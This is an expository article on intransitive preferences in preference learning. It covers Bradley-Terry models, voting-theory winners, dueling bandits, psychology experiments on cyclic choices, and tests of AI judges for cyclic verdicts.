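# Intransitive preferences and the limits of optimistic exploration in preference learning

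## Pairwise comparisons, cycles and the possible meanings of "best"

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another program, picks one of two options without scoring either. People tend to be more reliable at comparing options than at scoring them. The system has to use many such choices to work out which option is best, or how to behave so that judges will prefer what it does.

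Web search was an early application. A search company usually has several rankers, programs that order the documents for a query, and it needs to know which one its users like best. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual test, in which the engine interleaves the results of two rankers into one list and the user's response shows which ranker did better. Each test compares only one pair of rankers.

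Developers now use the same idea to train language models. A model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or an AI judge picks the better one, and training makes responses like the winner more likely. Many developers first use these judgments to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. In each round of online preference optimization, judges compare the current model's responses, developers use the results to update the model, and the updated model writes the next batch.

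Identifying the best response is simple if the comparisons produce a ranking, but they may not. Judges can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no response is best in the sense of beating all the others. A system that learns from such judges will either settle on some behavior or keep changing, and the outcome depends on what its designers meant by "best".

### From comparisons to scores

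Let P(i,j) be the probability that a judge chooses option i over option j. The table of all these probabilities is the preference matrix. Since one of the two must win, P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1. Option i beats option j if P(i,j) is above one half. The probability can reflect several kinds of variation at once, such as one person wavering, different people disagreeing, or an AI judge giving a different verdict on a second run. The learning system has to estimate the matrix from individual verdicts.

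Most methods simplify the matrix by assuming that each option has a score. The standard version is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It gives option i a score r(i) and sets

P(i,j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns a score difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into near certainty. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Under this model, odds multiply along a chain. If i beats j with probability 0.7 and j beats k with probability 0.7, the odds of i against k are 7/3 times 7/3, which makes P(i,k) about 0.84. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward models for language models use the same formula, with r now a function of the prompt and the response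 together, so they can score responses that nobody has compared.

Transitivity, which makes scores possible, means that if i is preferred to j and j to k, then i is preferred to k. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) lists several strengths of transitivity for probabilistic preferences. Suppose P(i,j), the probability that i is preferred to j, and P(j,k) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires P(i,k) to be at least one half. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(i,k) to be at least as large as the smaller of the two probabilities, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger.

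The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong form. It cannot represent a cycle, because one option beats another in the model exactly when its score is higher, and a cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Fang and colleagues also note that a preference matrix over n options has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the model has only n − 1 free scores. With five options, four scores must determine ten preferences.

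A bad fit does not prove a cycle, though. Bengs and colleagues give a matrix in which option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each, while option 2 beats option 3 every time. The ranking 1, 2, 3 agrees with every pair. But the matrix violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require option 1 to beat option 3 every time, and no Bradley-Terry scores fit it.

A cycle is a sequence of options in which each beats the next with probability above one half, and the last beats the first with probability above one half. Preferences that contain at least one cycle are intransitive. Noise can make single verdicts look cyclic even when the underlying probabilities are not. For example, a judge who tosses a fair coin for each of the three pairs among A, B and C will produce a cycle one time in four. Distinguishing real cycles from noise is therefore a statistical problem that requires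 repeated comparisons of the same pairs.

### How consistent judges produce a cycle

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle even when every judge ranks the options consistently. The classic case is Condorcet's paradox, which *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with three voters. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. By two votes to one, the majority prefers A to B (voters one and three), B to C (voters one and two) and C to A (voters two and three).

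The same cycle can arise in a training set. If a company sends each comparison to one of these three people at random, it will find P(A,B) = P(B,C) = P(C,A) = 2/3. More data will make these estimates more precise but won't remove the cycle. Raters in the same pool often want different things from a response, so this is the most obvious way a cycle could get into a reward model's data.

One person's preferences can also form a cycle, with criteria taking the place of voters. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) cites May's 1954 observation that people who judge by several features often have nontransitive preferences. Its example is a rule that prefers whichever option is better on two features out of three. Suppose a reader uses this rule to judge responses A, B and C by accuracy, clarity and brevity.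 From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. The reader will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though they apply the same sensible rule each time.

A preference matrix can express everything a scalar reward can, and also rules like this one, which a scalar reward cannot. Colaço Carr and colleagues call pairwise preferences strictly more general in this formal sense. But with this generality, "the best option" no longer has an agreed meaning.

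### Five responses and their winners

This example has five responses to one prompt, labelled A to E. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, so these three form a cycle. Each of the three also beats D and E, with probability 0.55 each. D beats E with probability 0.95. Each entry in the table is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Borda score | Options beaten |
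|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 3 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 3 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 3 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.575 | 1 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.350 | 0 |

The most natural meaning of "best" is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. There is none here, because A loses to C, B loses to A, C loses to B, and D and E lose to all three.

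The Borda score of an option is its average probability of beating the others. For A it is (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.55 + 0.55)/4 = 0.525, and B and C get the same score. For D it is (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.95)/4 = 0.575. D is the Borda winner because it beats E so often, even though it loses to A, B and C more often than not.

A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of other options, whatever the margins. A, B and C each beat three others and D beats one, so A, B and C are all Copeland winners.

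The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. Here it is again A, B and C. Each of them beats D and E, and no smaller group qualifies because each of the three loses to one of the other two.

The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over options that wins at least half the time against every option. In this example, it puts probability one third on each of A, B and C. It beats A with probability (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5, counting A against itself as a toss-up, and the sum is the same for B and C. It beats each of D and E with probability 0.55. This is the only von Neumann winner in the example.

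Dudík and colleagues, who introduced the von Neumann winner to this field, use game theory to prove that one exists for every preference matrix. In their proof, two players each choose a distribution over options and draw one option from it, and the judge picks the winner. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest winning rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest rate to which the second player can hold the first. The players have the same choices and rules, so this rate must be one half. Some distribution therefore guarantees a winning rate of at least one half, whatever the opponent chooses. Ma and colleagues point out that social choice theorists call such a distribution a maximal lottery.

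Every option in the Smith set beats every option outside it, so it beats more options than any outsider can. Every Copeland winner is therefore in the Smith set. So is every option to which a von Neumann winner gives weight, because if a distribution put some weight on outsiders, the part of it inside the set would by itself beat the whole distribution more than half the time. Of these winners, only the Borda winner can fall outside the Smith set, as D does.

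The two meanings of "best" can disagree even without a cycle. If we remove B and C, preferences among the remaining three responses are transitive, and A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both of the others. But D has a higher Borda score, (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70 compared with A's 0.55, because it beats the third response by a larger margin than A does. With the cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, so nobody can settle the disagreement by appealing to one.

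There are good reasons to choose the Borda winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that one always exists, and argues that when it differs from the Condorcet winner, it can reflect the underlying preferences better and is more robust to estimation errors. A count of wins also ignores the margins, which carry information. In the five-response example, a judge prefers A to D only 55 times in 100, which is weak support for choosing A over D.

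The weakness of a Borda score is that it depends on which other options are in the set. Removing E, the response that loses to everything, barely moves the scores of A, B and C, to about 0.517, but D falls to 0.45 and goes from first place to last, even though nothing about D has changed. This matters a good deal for a learning system, since the set of responses it compares may be an accident of how it samples.

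Copeland winners have a milder form of this problem, which Dudík and colleagues show by adding a clone, an exact copy of an existing option. If we add a copy of A to the example, C beats both copies and now has four wins, while A, its copy and B still have three, so C becomes the only Copeland winner. The von Neumann winner only splits A's one-third probability between the two copies. For this reason, Dudík and colleagues regard it as the better generalization of the Condorcet winner, particularly for learners whose options include many near-duplicates, as those of language models certainly do.

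The von Neumann winner can give no weight to the Copeland winner. Dudík and colleagues construct an example with five options, in which the first three form a cycle and share the weight equally. The fourth is the Copeland winner because it beats three of its four opponents, more than any other option does, and it is also the Borda winner. An equal mixture of the first three nevertheless beats it with probability about 0.52. Such cases seem to be rare in search data. When the same researchers sampled preference matrices from a Microsoft collection of rankers, the von Neumann winner gave weight to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of them.

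### Policies and the KL penalty

A von Neumann winner is a distribution, which may seem odd when, for example, a search company wants to install one ranker. The form is natural for a language model, which already produces a distribution over responses to each prompt, called its policy.

Policies differ in how often they lose to an opponent chosen to beat them. A policy that always gives A loses to C with probability 0.8, while one that always gives D loses to its worst opponents with probability only 0.55. D is therefore the hardest single response to exploit, even though it lies outside the Smith set, and only a mixture does better. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by how well the best opponent can do against it. It is zero for the even mixture of A, B and C.

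In practice developers rarely let a model move freely towards any of these targets. They start from a reference policy, usually a model that already writes well, and penalize departures from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL for short:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the new policy gives response y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability, and the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. With a reward r, training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times this penalty. The number β is the KL weight. The solution multiplies each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales so that the total is one.

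A small β lets the policy move far from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, then with β = 1 the better response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the choice between them is nearly deterministic.

The same penalty can be added to the game between two policies, with each player penalized for its own distance from the reference policy. The equilibrium of that game is the Nash policy, and with no penalty it is a von Neumann winner. A penalty can also make the equilibrium more stable. Ma and colleagues consider two options that are almost evenly matched. Without a penalty, the equilibrium puts all its weight on whichever option is slightly preferred, so a tiny change in the preferences can move all the weight to the other. They prove that with a suitably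 curved penalty, the equilibrium is unique and shifts only in proportion to the change in the preferences. This stability is useful to a learner that has to estimate those preferences from limited data.

### Bandits, regret and optimism

So far we have treated the preference matrix as known, but a learner has to discover it through comparisons, and each comparison has a downside, such as showing a user a poor ranking. The standard model for this problem builds on the ordinary bandit problem, in which the learner picks one option each round and receives a noisy numerical reward. Its regret is how much less total reward it gets than if it had picked the best option every time. To keep regret low, it has to use options that have worked well while still trying those it knows too little about.

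Optimism in the face of uncertainty is the classic way to strike the balance. The learner computes for each option the average reward so far and a confidence interval around it. It then picks the option whose interval reaches highest, as if each uncertain option were as good as the data still allow. A common choice for the upper end of the interval is

average + √(α ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the learner has tried this option, and α is a constant that sets the caution. The extra term shrinks as n grows, so a well-known option gets little benefit of the doubt and a neglected one gets a lot.

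Suppose one option has an average reward of 0.60 over 900 rounds and another has 0.50 over 100 rounds. With α = 1, their upper bounds are about 0.69 and 0.76, so the learner picks the second option despite its lower average. If the second option keeps averaging 0.50, its bound drops below the first option's after about 100 more tries, and the learner returns to the first.

To see why this works, suppose all the intervals contain the true averages, and some option's true average is Δ below the best option's. The learner picks this option only if its upper bound is at least the best option's upper bound, which is at least the best option's true average. An option's upper bound is at most two interval half-widths above its own true average, so two half-widths must be at least Δ. Trying the option more often narrows its interval, so this can hold only while n is at most about 4α ln t / Δ². The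 number of times the learner tries each inferior option therefore grows only logarithmically with time, and so does the regret.

A dueling bandit replaces the numerical reward with a comparison. In each round the learner picks two options, which may be the same one twice, and sees which wins. When a Condorcet winner exists, an option's margin is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus one half. Bengs and colleagues give the usual regret for a round as the average of the two options' margins. This regret is zero only if the learner compares the Condorcet winner with itself, which amounts to committing to it. Strong regret is the larger of the two margins and weak regret the smaller, so weak regret is zero whenever one of the two options is the Condorcet winner.

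Without a Condorcet winner, this formula can give a negative regret. In the five-response example, if A is treated as the best response and the learner compares C with itself, the regret is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. One therefore has to choose another target. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), work from 2013 dropped the assumption that options have utilities and took the Borda and Copeland scores from voting theory, and the von Neumann winner followed in 2015.

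The definition of "best" determines whether a learner has succeeded. A learner that settles on D and compares it with itself forever has zero regret against the Borda winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2018) measures regret by comparing the share of opponents that each chosen option beats with a Copeland winner's share. On that measure, the learner's regret grows by 1 every round, because D beats a quarter of its opponents, A beats three quarters, and both places in the duel count. On the von Neumann test, which compares the learner with the best fixed opponent, it loses by a margin of 0.05 every round. A learner that settles on A has no Copeland regret, but it falls behind by 0.05 a round on the Borda score and by 0.3 a round against C. Only a learner that keeps mixing A, B and C evenly has no regret on the von Neumann test, and its Borda score stays below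 D's.

Optimism can be extended to duels by putting confidence intervals around the entries of the preference matrix, but the ordinary bandit's target, the option with the highest average reward, has no single equivalent. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), an earlier version of the survey by Bengs and colleagues, describes one method that keeps as candidates all options that could still turn out to beat every other. In the five-response example, enough data will rule out every candidate. The paper also describes a way to turn duels back into an ordinary bandit by letting each option fight a random opponent and counting a win as a reward of 1. An option's average reward is then its Borda score, and the ordinary guarantees apply, so an optimistic learner will converge on D even though three responses beat it. Training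 a language model also involves a reward model, a KL penalty and a changing supply of the model's own responses, and its designers may never have chosen among these targets. When the targets differ, which of them does the learner reach, if any?

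## Choice experiments and recorded comparisons: do people's preferences cycle?

How much the choice of target matters depends on how often real preferences cycle. Psychologists have looked for cycles in individual people's preferences since the 1950s, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles. A simple gamble has only two features, the prize and the chance of winning it, and an experimenter can set both exactly.

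### Tversky's gambles and the case against them

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce a cycle. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each step from a to e took 25 cents off the prize and added 1/24 to the chance of winning, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to overlook a difference of 1/24 and take the bigger prize when they chose between neighbours. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference between a and e and take the better odds. Their choices would then form a cycle: a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a.

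Tversky screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One participant took the bigger prize in every neighbouring pair between 75% and 85% of the time, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Apart from ties, weak stochastic transitivity fails exactly when the choice probabilities contain a cycle, and Tversky rejected it for five of the eight. Another participant described the expected rule almost perfectly in an interview afterwards, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

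Tversky wanted to find out whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, not how common they are, and he picked both the gambles and the participants for that purpose. Fewer students met the screening criterion when he changed the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 new students, 13 met it with the original gambles, 6 when he widened the gaps between the probabilities, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

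Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that these data show intransitive preferences. Part of their case is that Tversky compared his test statistic with an ordinary chi-square distribution, which is wrong for a hypothesis made up of inequalities. They cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne in which only one of the violations remains significant under the correct distribution. Few people seem to have noticed this correction. Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of it in 20 years, but 110 studies after 1985 that credit Tversky with showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice. Tversky's paper is now a standard reference in machine learning too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* when they say that reward models handle intransitive human preferences poorly.

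The rest of the case is that people change their minds. Someone may rank the options consistently at every moment, but not always in the same order, and then behaves like Condorcet's three voters taking turns. Such a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a different test, the triangle inequality:

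P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2.

At most two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x" can be true in a single ranking. The probabilities of these three choices therefore add up to at most 2, even if the person switches between rankings. In the three-voter pattern, each probability is 2/3, so they add up to exactly 2.

Under this test, the violation is significant for only one of Tversky's eight participants, and in only 4 of 107 sets of pooled group data, which is about what chance alone would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, again with 20 choices per pair. They used three sets of gambles: Tversky's own with updated prizes, a set with equal expected values, and a set with gift certificates as prizes. Only one student violated the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. In simulations the test detected 77%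 of randomly generated violations, so low statistical power is not an obvious explanation for the result.

### Intransitive people and cyclic matrices

These psychologists argued about whether a person ever holds an intransitive preference. A learning system works from the preference matrix, which can contain a cycle even if the person is transitive at every moment. The triangle inequality permits a cycle as long as the three choice probabilities around it add up to no more than two. So the finding that most data satisfy the inequality doesn't mean that most preference matrices are free of cycles.

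Conversely, people who hold intransitive preferences most of the time can have perfectly transitive choice probabilities, and people with one fixed ranking can violate the triangle inequality because they make mistakes. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives examples of both. The table compares these cases with the person who has three rankings.

| Person choosing among X, Y and Z | P(X,Y) | P(Y,Z) | P(Z,X) | Ever intransitive? | Triangle inequality | Cycle in the matrix? |
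|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks them XYZ, YZX or ZXY, each a third of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | No | Holds | Yes |
| Has one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third, and the ranking XYZ a third | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Yes | Holds | No |
| Always ranks them XYZ, but errs on 10%, 10% and 30% of choices | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No | Fails (total 2.1) | No |

In the second row, the two opposite cycles cancel out and X is a Condorcet winner. This person would be a striking discovery for a psychologist, but a learner would have no difficulty with them. The first row has no Condorcet winner for the learner to converge on, although the psychologist would find nothing unusual there.

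So the argument about changing rankings, the main defense of human rationality, offers little reassurance to someone training a system on human choices. The argument about chance does apply to training, because with 20 choices per pair, the observed frequencies can easily form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities don't.

### Designs that separate error from preference

By the 2010s most researchers thought real cycles were very rare. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) noted that Tversky's result remained controversial because his analysis did not allow for participants having different true rankings. According to Birnbaum, he and Gutierrez found very few people who systematically violated transitivity in their experiments, which had 1,405 participants in all.

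Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that earlier experimenters had lacked a good recipe for choosing the gambles. They started from a mathematical curiosity, the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, in which three random quantities beat one another in a circle. One of their triples shows how it works. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
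- Y pays 10 in every case.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

Gamble X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

A hundred students at the University of Warwick made each choice in 11 triples of gambles twice, then played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Butler and Pogrebna designed ten of the triples to produce cycles, and 26.5% of the response patterns in those ten were cyclic. The rate ranged from 18% in two of them to 59% in the triple above. In the eleventh triple, a control, it was 6%. In most of the cycles, students chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, which is the opposite direction to the paradox.

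The average of 26.5% is close to the 25% that students would have produced by tossing coins. The repeated answers are more informative. Out of 1,000 opportunities (100 students and ten triples), students gave the same three answers both times on 366, and 117 of those repeated patterns were cyclic. Coin tossers would have repeated themselves about 125 times, with about 31 cycles. The repeated cycles aren't conclusive evidence of intransitive preferences, because a person who is sure about two of the pairs and tosses a coin for the third can cycle half the time and repeat the same cycle a quarter of the time. Ruling that out requires estimating a separate error rate for each pair.

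The pooled frequencies matter for a learner that questions the whole group, and in the triple above they are clearly cyclic. Out of 200 choices for each pair, 71.5% favoured Y over X, 64.5% favoured Z over Y, and 73% favoured X over Z. A mixture of students with different rankings could account for most of this but not quite all, because it would give three proportions that add up to at most 2, and these add up to 2.09. The excess is small enough to be chance.

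Butler and Pogrebna also had the students choose from all three gambles at once. If each choice comes from some ranking of the gambles, students can't choose Y from the three more often than they choose it over Z alone. They chose Y over Z 35.5% of the time, but chose it from the three 48.5% of the time. Either many of them had no ranking behind their pairwise choices, or the third gamble changed how they saw the other two. A preference matrix contains only pairwise comparisons, so it can't represent an effect of the third gamble.

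Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated the missing error rates. The model assumes that each participant has one true pattern of preferences, which may be cyclic, and answers wrongly on each pair with a fixed probability that can differ between pairs. Repeating a question makes it possible to estimate this probability. If a person errs with probability e, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18% of answers change, e is 0.1. Birnbaum fitted the model to each triple twice, first allowing the two cyclic patterns and then excluding both, and compared the fits.

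The number of triples counted as containing real cycles depends on the standard of proof. Excluding the cyclic patterns made the model's fit significantly worse, at the 1% level, in 8 of the 11 triples, but Birnbaum calls the evidence convincing in only 3. In those 3, the estimated shares of participants with one particular cycle are 51%, 34% and 38%, with lower confidence limits of 40%, 19% and 24%. The average estimate for that cycle across all 11 triples is 18%.

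The triple with the highest estimate is also the one that the model fits worst. Of the 59 students who gave the cycle the first time, 33 gave some other pattern the second time, while only 13 changed to the cycle from something else. The students ranked the three gambles between the two rounds, and some may well have adjusted their preferences as a result. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same, so the 51% estimate deserves less trust than its confidence interval suggests.

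An average of 18% could mean that a few people always cycle or that many people sometimes do. To find out which, Birnbaum gave four of the triples to 24 undergraduates in a 2021 experiment. They faced each choice problem 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. Birnbaum set aside the data from two students who answered more or less at random. Of the remaining 22, seven had significantly cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and cyclic patterns made up about 14% of the estimated total. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was transitive.

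One participant had the same cyclic preferences almost throughout the experiment. Another made mostly transitive choices at first, but in the last eight sessions always gave the same cycle for all four triples. The second participant's overall frequencies satisfy weak stochastic transitivity in three of the four triples, so a learner that averaged over all 30 sessions would have missed most of these cycles. A learner that began near the end would have found almost only cycles.

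The rates also differ greatly between the two experiments. The cycle that the model assigned to 51% of the Warwick students accounted for only 2% of patterns in Birnbaum's study of the same triple. Birnbaum's participants were American students playing for dollars, and one draw of a coloured marble settled both gambles in a pair, whereas the Warwick gambles were independent. If changes this modest can almost entirely remove a cycle, a rate measured on gambles is unlikely to apply to essays or computer code.

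Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, do without a specific model of errors and use response times. People generally decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when their preference is stronger, so mistakes tend to be slow. For each pair, the method compares how often a person chose x within t seconds with how often they chose y within t seconds. If x is ahead for every value of t, the person prefers x. In symbols, let W(x,t) be the probability that the person chooses x from the pair and takes at most t seconds to do so. The condition is then

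W(x,t) ≥ W(y,t) for every t.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the conclusion holds for any noise distribution with a mean of zero. When t is very large, W(x,t) equals P(x,y), so the condition requires x to win at least half the time. Every cycle the method finds therefore also violates weak stochastic transitivity, which makes these results more relevant to a learner than those based on the triangle inequality.

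They applied the method to data from two existing experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 participants faced each of 20 pairs 48 times, and in the second, 30 participants faced each of 10 pairs 20 times. The method could determine every preference in 21% of the possible loops of gambles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% of each person's fully determined loops were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. In the most frequent cycles, people's choices on small trade-offs conflict with their choice on a large one. For instance, they give up a little prize money for slightly better odds several times in a row, then accept much worse odds for a much larger prize, which returns them to the gamble they started with. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from Tversky's.

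Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. I would put the claim more weakly, if only because the theorem is about true choice frequencies and the experiments provide only samples. In one of their own examples, the weakest preference in the cycle is for a gamble that the participant chose in 12 of 20 trials. A fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about one time in four, so some of the cycles in the smaller experiment are probably due to chance.

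Researchers chose nearly all of these gambles hoping to find cycles. This selection is less of a concern with data collected for other reasons.

### Search rankers and elections

The evidence on search rankers comes from research on dueling bandits. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi and colleagues took sets of rankers from MSLR, a public Microsoft collection of search queries and documents, and checked how often a set contained a Condorcet winner, a ranker that beats all the others. Larger sets had one less often, which is a practical problem for a company with many rankers to compare. The duels were simulated from human ratings of each document's relevance, which a model of user behavior turned into clicks.

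Counting Condorcet winners also gives only a lower limit on the number of cycles. If no option beats all the others and there are no ties, there must be a cycle, because moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an option already visited. Cycles can also occur when there is a Condorcet winner, since one ranker may beat all the others while three weaker ones beat each other in a circle. Such a cycle does little harm to a learner looking for the Condorcet winner, but it rules out an exact Bradley-Terry fit.

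Elections record what large groups want when voters rank the candidates or surveys ask them to. In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, Van Deemen (2014) reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections, large and small, and found a Condorcet cycle in 25 of them (9.4%). The true rate may well be lower, because researchers are more likely to write about a paradox when they find one. Elections also tend to have few serious candidates, who often fall along a single left–right line, and this makes cycles less likely. A language model, by contrast, can produce any number of responses to a prompt, and they can differ in many ways at once.

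### Human judgments of language model responses

Nobody seems to have published the rate at which people's judgments of language model responses form cycles. Most of the large public collections of human preferences can't be used to calculate that rate.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but it tests transitivity only in AI judges, not in the people. The human labels come from three older collections. The largest, SHP-2, infers preferences from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody compared two answers directly. It counts comment A as preferred to comment B if A has the higher score even though it appeared later and had less time to collect votes.

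Comparisons derived from scores cannot form a cycle, because the scores, like those in a Bradley-Terry model, place every item on a single scale. This would be true even if the readers' real preferences were thoroughly cyclic, so a Bradley-Terry model's good fit to such a dataset is not evidence that those preferences are transitive.

Another of the three sources is Chatbot Arena, where a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two models and votes for one. Here people really do compare the responses, but a cycle needs at least three options, and each prompt has only two. Many users compare the same two models on different prompts, so one could look for cycles among the models instead. Such a cycle would matter for ranking models, but it would not show whether three responses to the same prompt form a cycle, which is what matters when a model learns from comparisons of its own responses.

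A third response to each prompt would help, but only if each pair has more than one label. Suppose three responses follow the Bradley-Terry model, with A beating B and B beating C with probability 0.7 each, and A beating C with probability 0.84. With one label per pair, the labels will form a cycle about 15% of the time. If preferences are truly cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A with probability 2/3 each, the labels will form a cycle only a third of the time and a ranking otherwise, so three labels are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

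Some researchers have therefore built cyclic preferences themselves. Zhang and colleagues did so to test whether a model can learn them, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated several responses to each prompt separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so response A may beat B on instruction following, B may beat C on honesty, and C may beat A on helpfulness. The ratings on any single criterion put the responses in order, perhaps with ties, so the cycle appears only when the criterion changes between pairs.

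People do sometimes switch criteria in this way. Tversky's participants chose by the prize for some pairs and by the odds for others. But a researcher who selects the criterion for each pair and keeps the triples that form a cycle learns only that the ratings make cycles possible. The ratings also come from an AI judge rather than people. Zhang and colleagues illustrate real-world cycles with rock-paper-scissors and a hypothetical preference among fruits, neither of which is evidence of how often people's judgments of text are cyclic.

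The same caution applies to cycles found in model benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, along with measures such as running time and output length. It compared pairs of language models by a majority vote across three measures at a time, and found at least one cycle among three models in 51 of the 57 subjects. Unlike the UltraFeedback sets, these cycles use one rule for every pair. But the search covered all 20 ways of choosing three measures from six, and a subject counted as cyclic if any one of them produced a cycle. The result shows that cycles are easy to find once accuracy is weighed against measures such as running time and output length, but it doesn't show how likely a user with particular priorities is to meet one.

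Measuring how often human preferences cycle would take a different kind of dataset, with at least three responses to each prompt and many judgments of every pair. If each response beats the next with probability 2/3, about 55 judgments per pair give an 80% chance of detecting that pair's preference at the usual 5% significance level. If the probability is 0.6, it takes about 150. With either number, all three pairs will reach significance only about half the time. A single prompt with three responses could therefore require 450 judgments or more, while *LFQA-HP-1M* averages about four per question.

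## Tests of AI judges for cyclic verdicts

Researchers can ask an AI judge about the same pair as often as they like, so AI judges can supply the repeated comparisons that nobody has collected from people. Cycles in an AI judge's verdicts also matter more directly for training. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes pairwise verdicts from AI judges as a core component in training leading models such as Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3. Some developers instead use a reward model, whose scores cannot form a cycle. But when an AI judge compares responses during online training, any cycle in its verdicts feeds directly into the next update.

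### How a test works

The basic test takes three responses to one prompt and has the judge compare each pair. Many judges have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. A judge that always picked the first response would choose A from the pair (A, B), B from (B, C) and C from (C, A), producing a cycle that depends only on the order of presentation. Careful tests therefore present each pair in both orders. They also repeat each call, because a model can change its answer even at temperature zero, the setting that makes it give its most likely answer.

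Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this test on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark with stored responses from many models. They measured the judge's preference by the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers, averaged over two calls in each order, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Their main measure is the share of instructions on which the three results violate transitivity.

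Their second measure, soft deviation, also takes account of how strong the preferences are. It uses the log-odds s(A,B) = ln(P(A,B)/(1 − P(A,B))). Under the Bradley-Terry model, any two pairs determine the third:

P(A,B) = σ(s(A,C) − s(B,C)).

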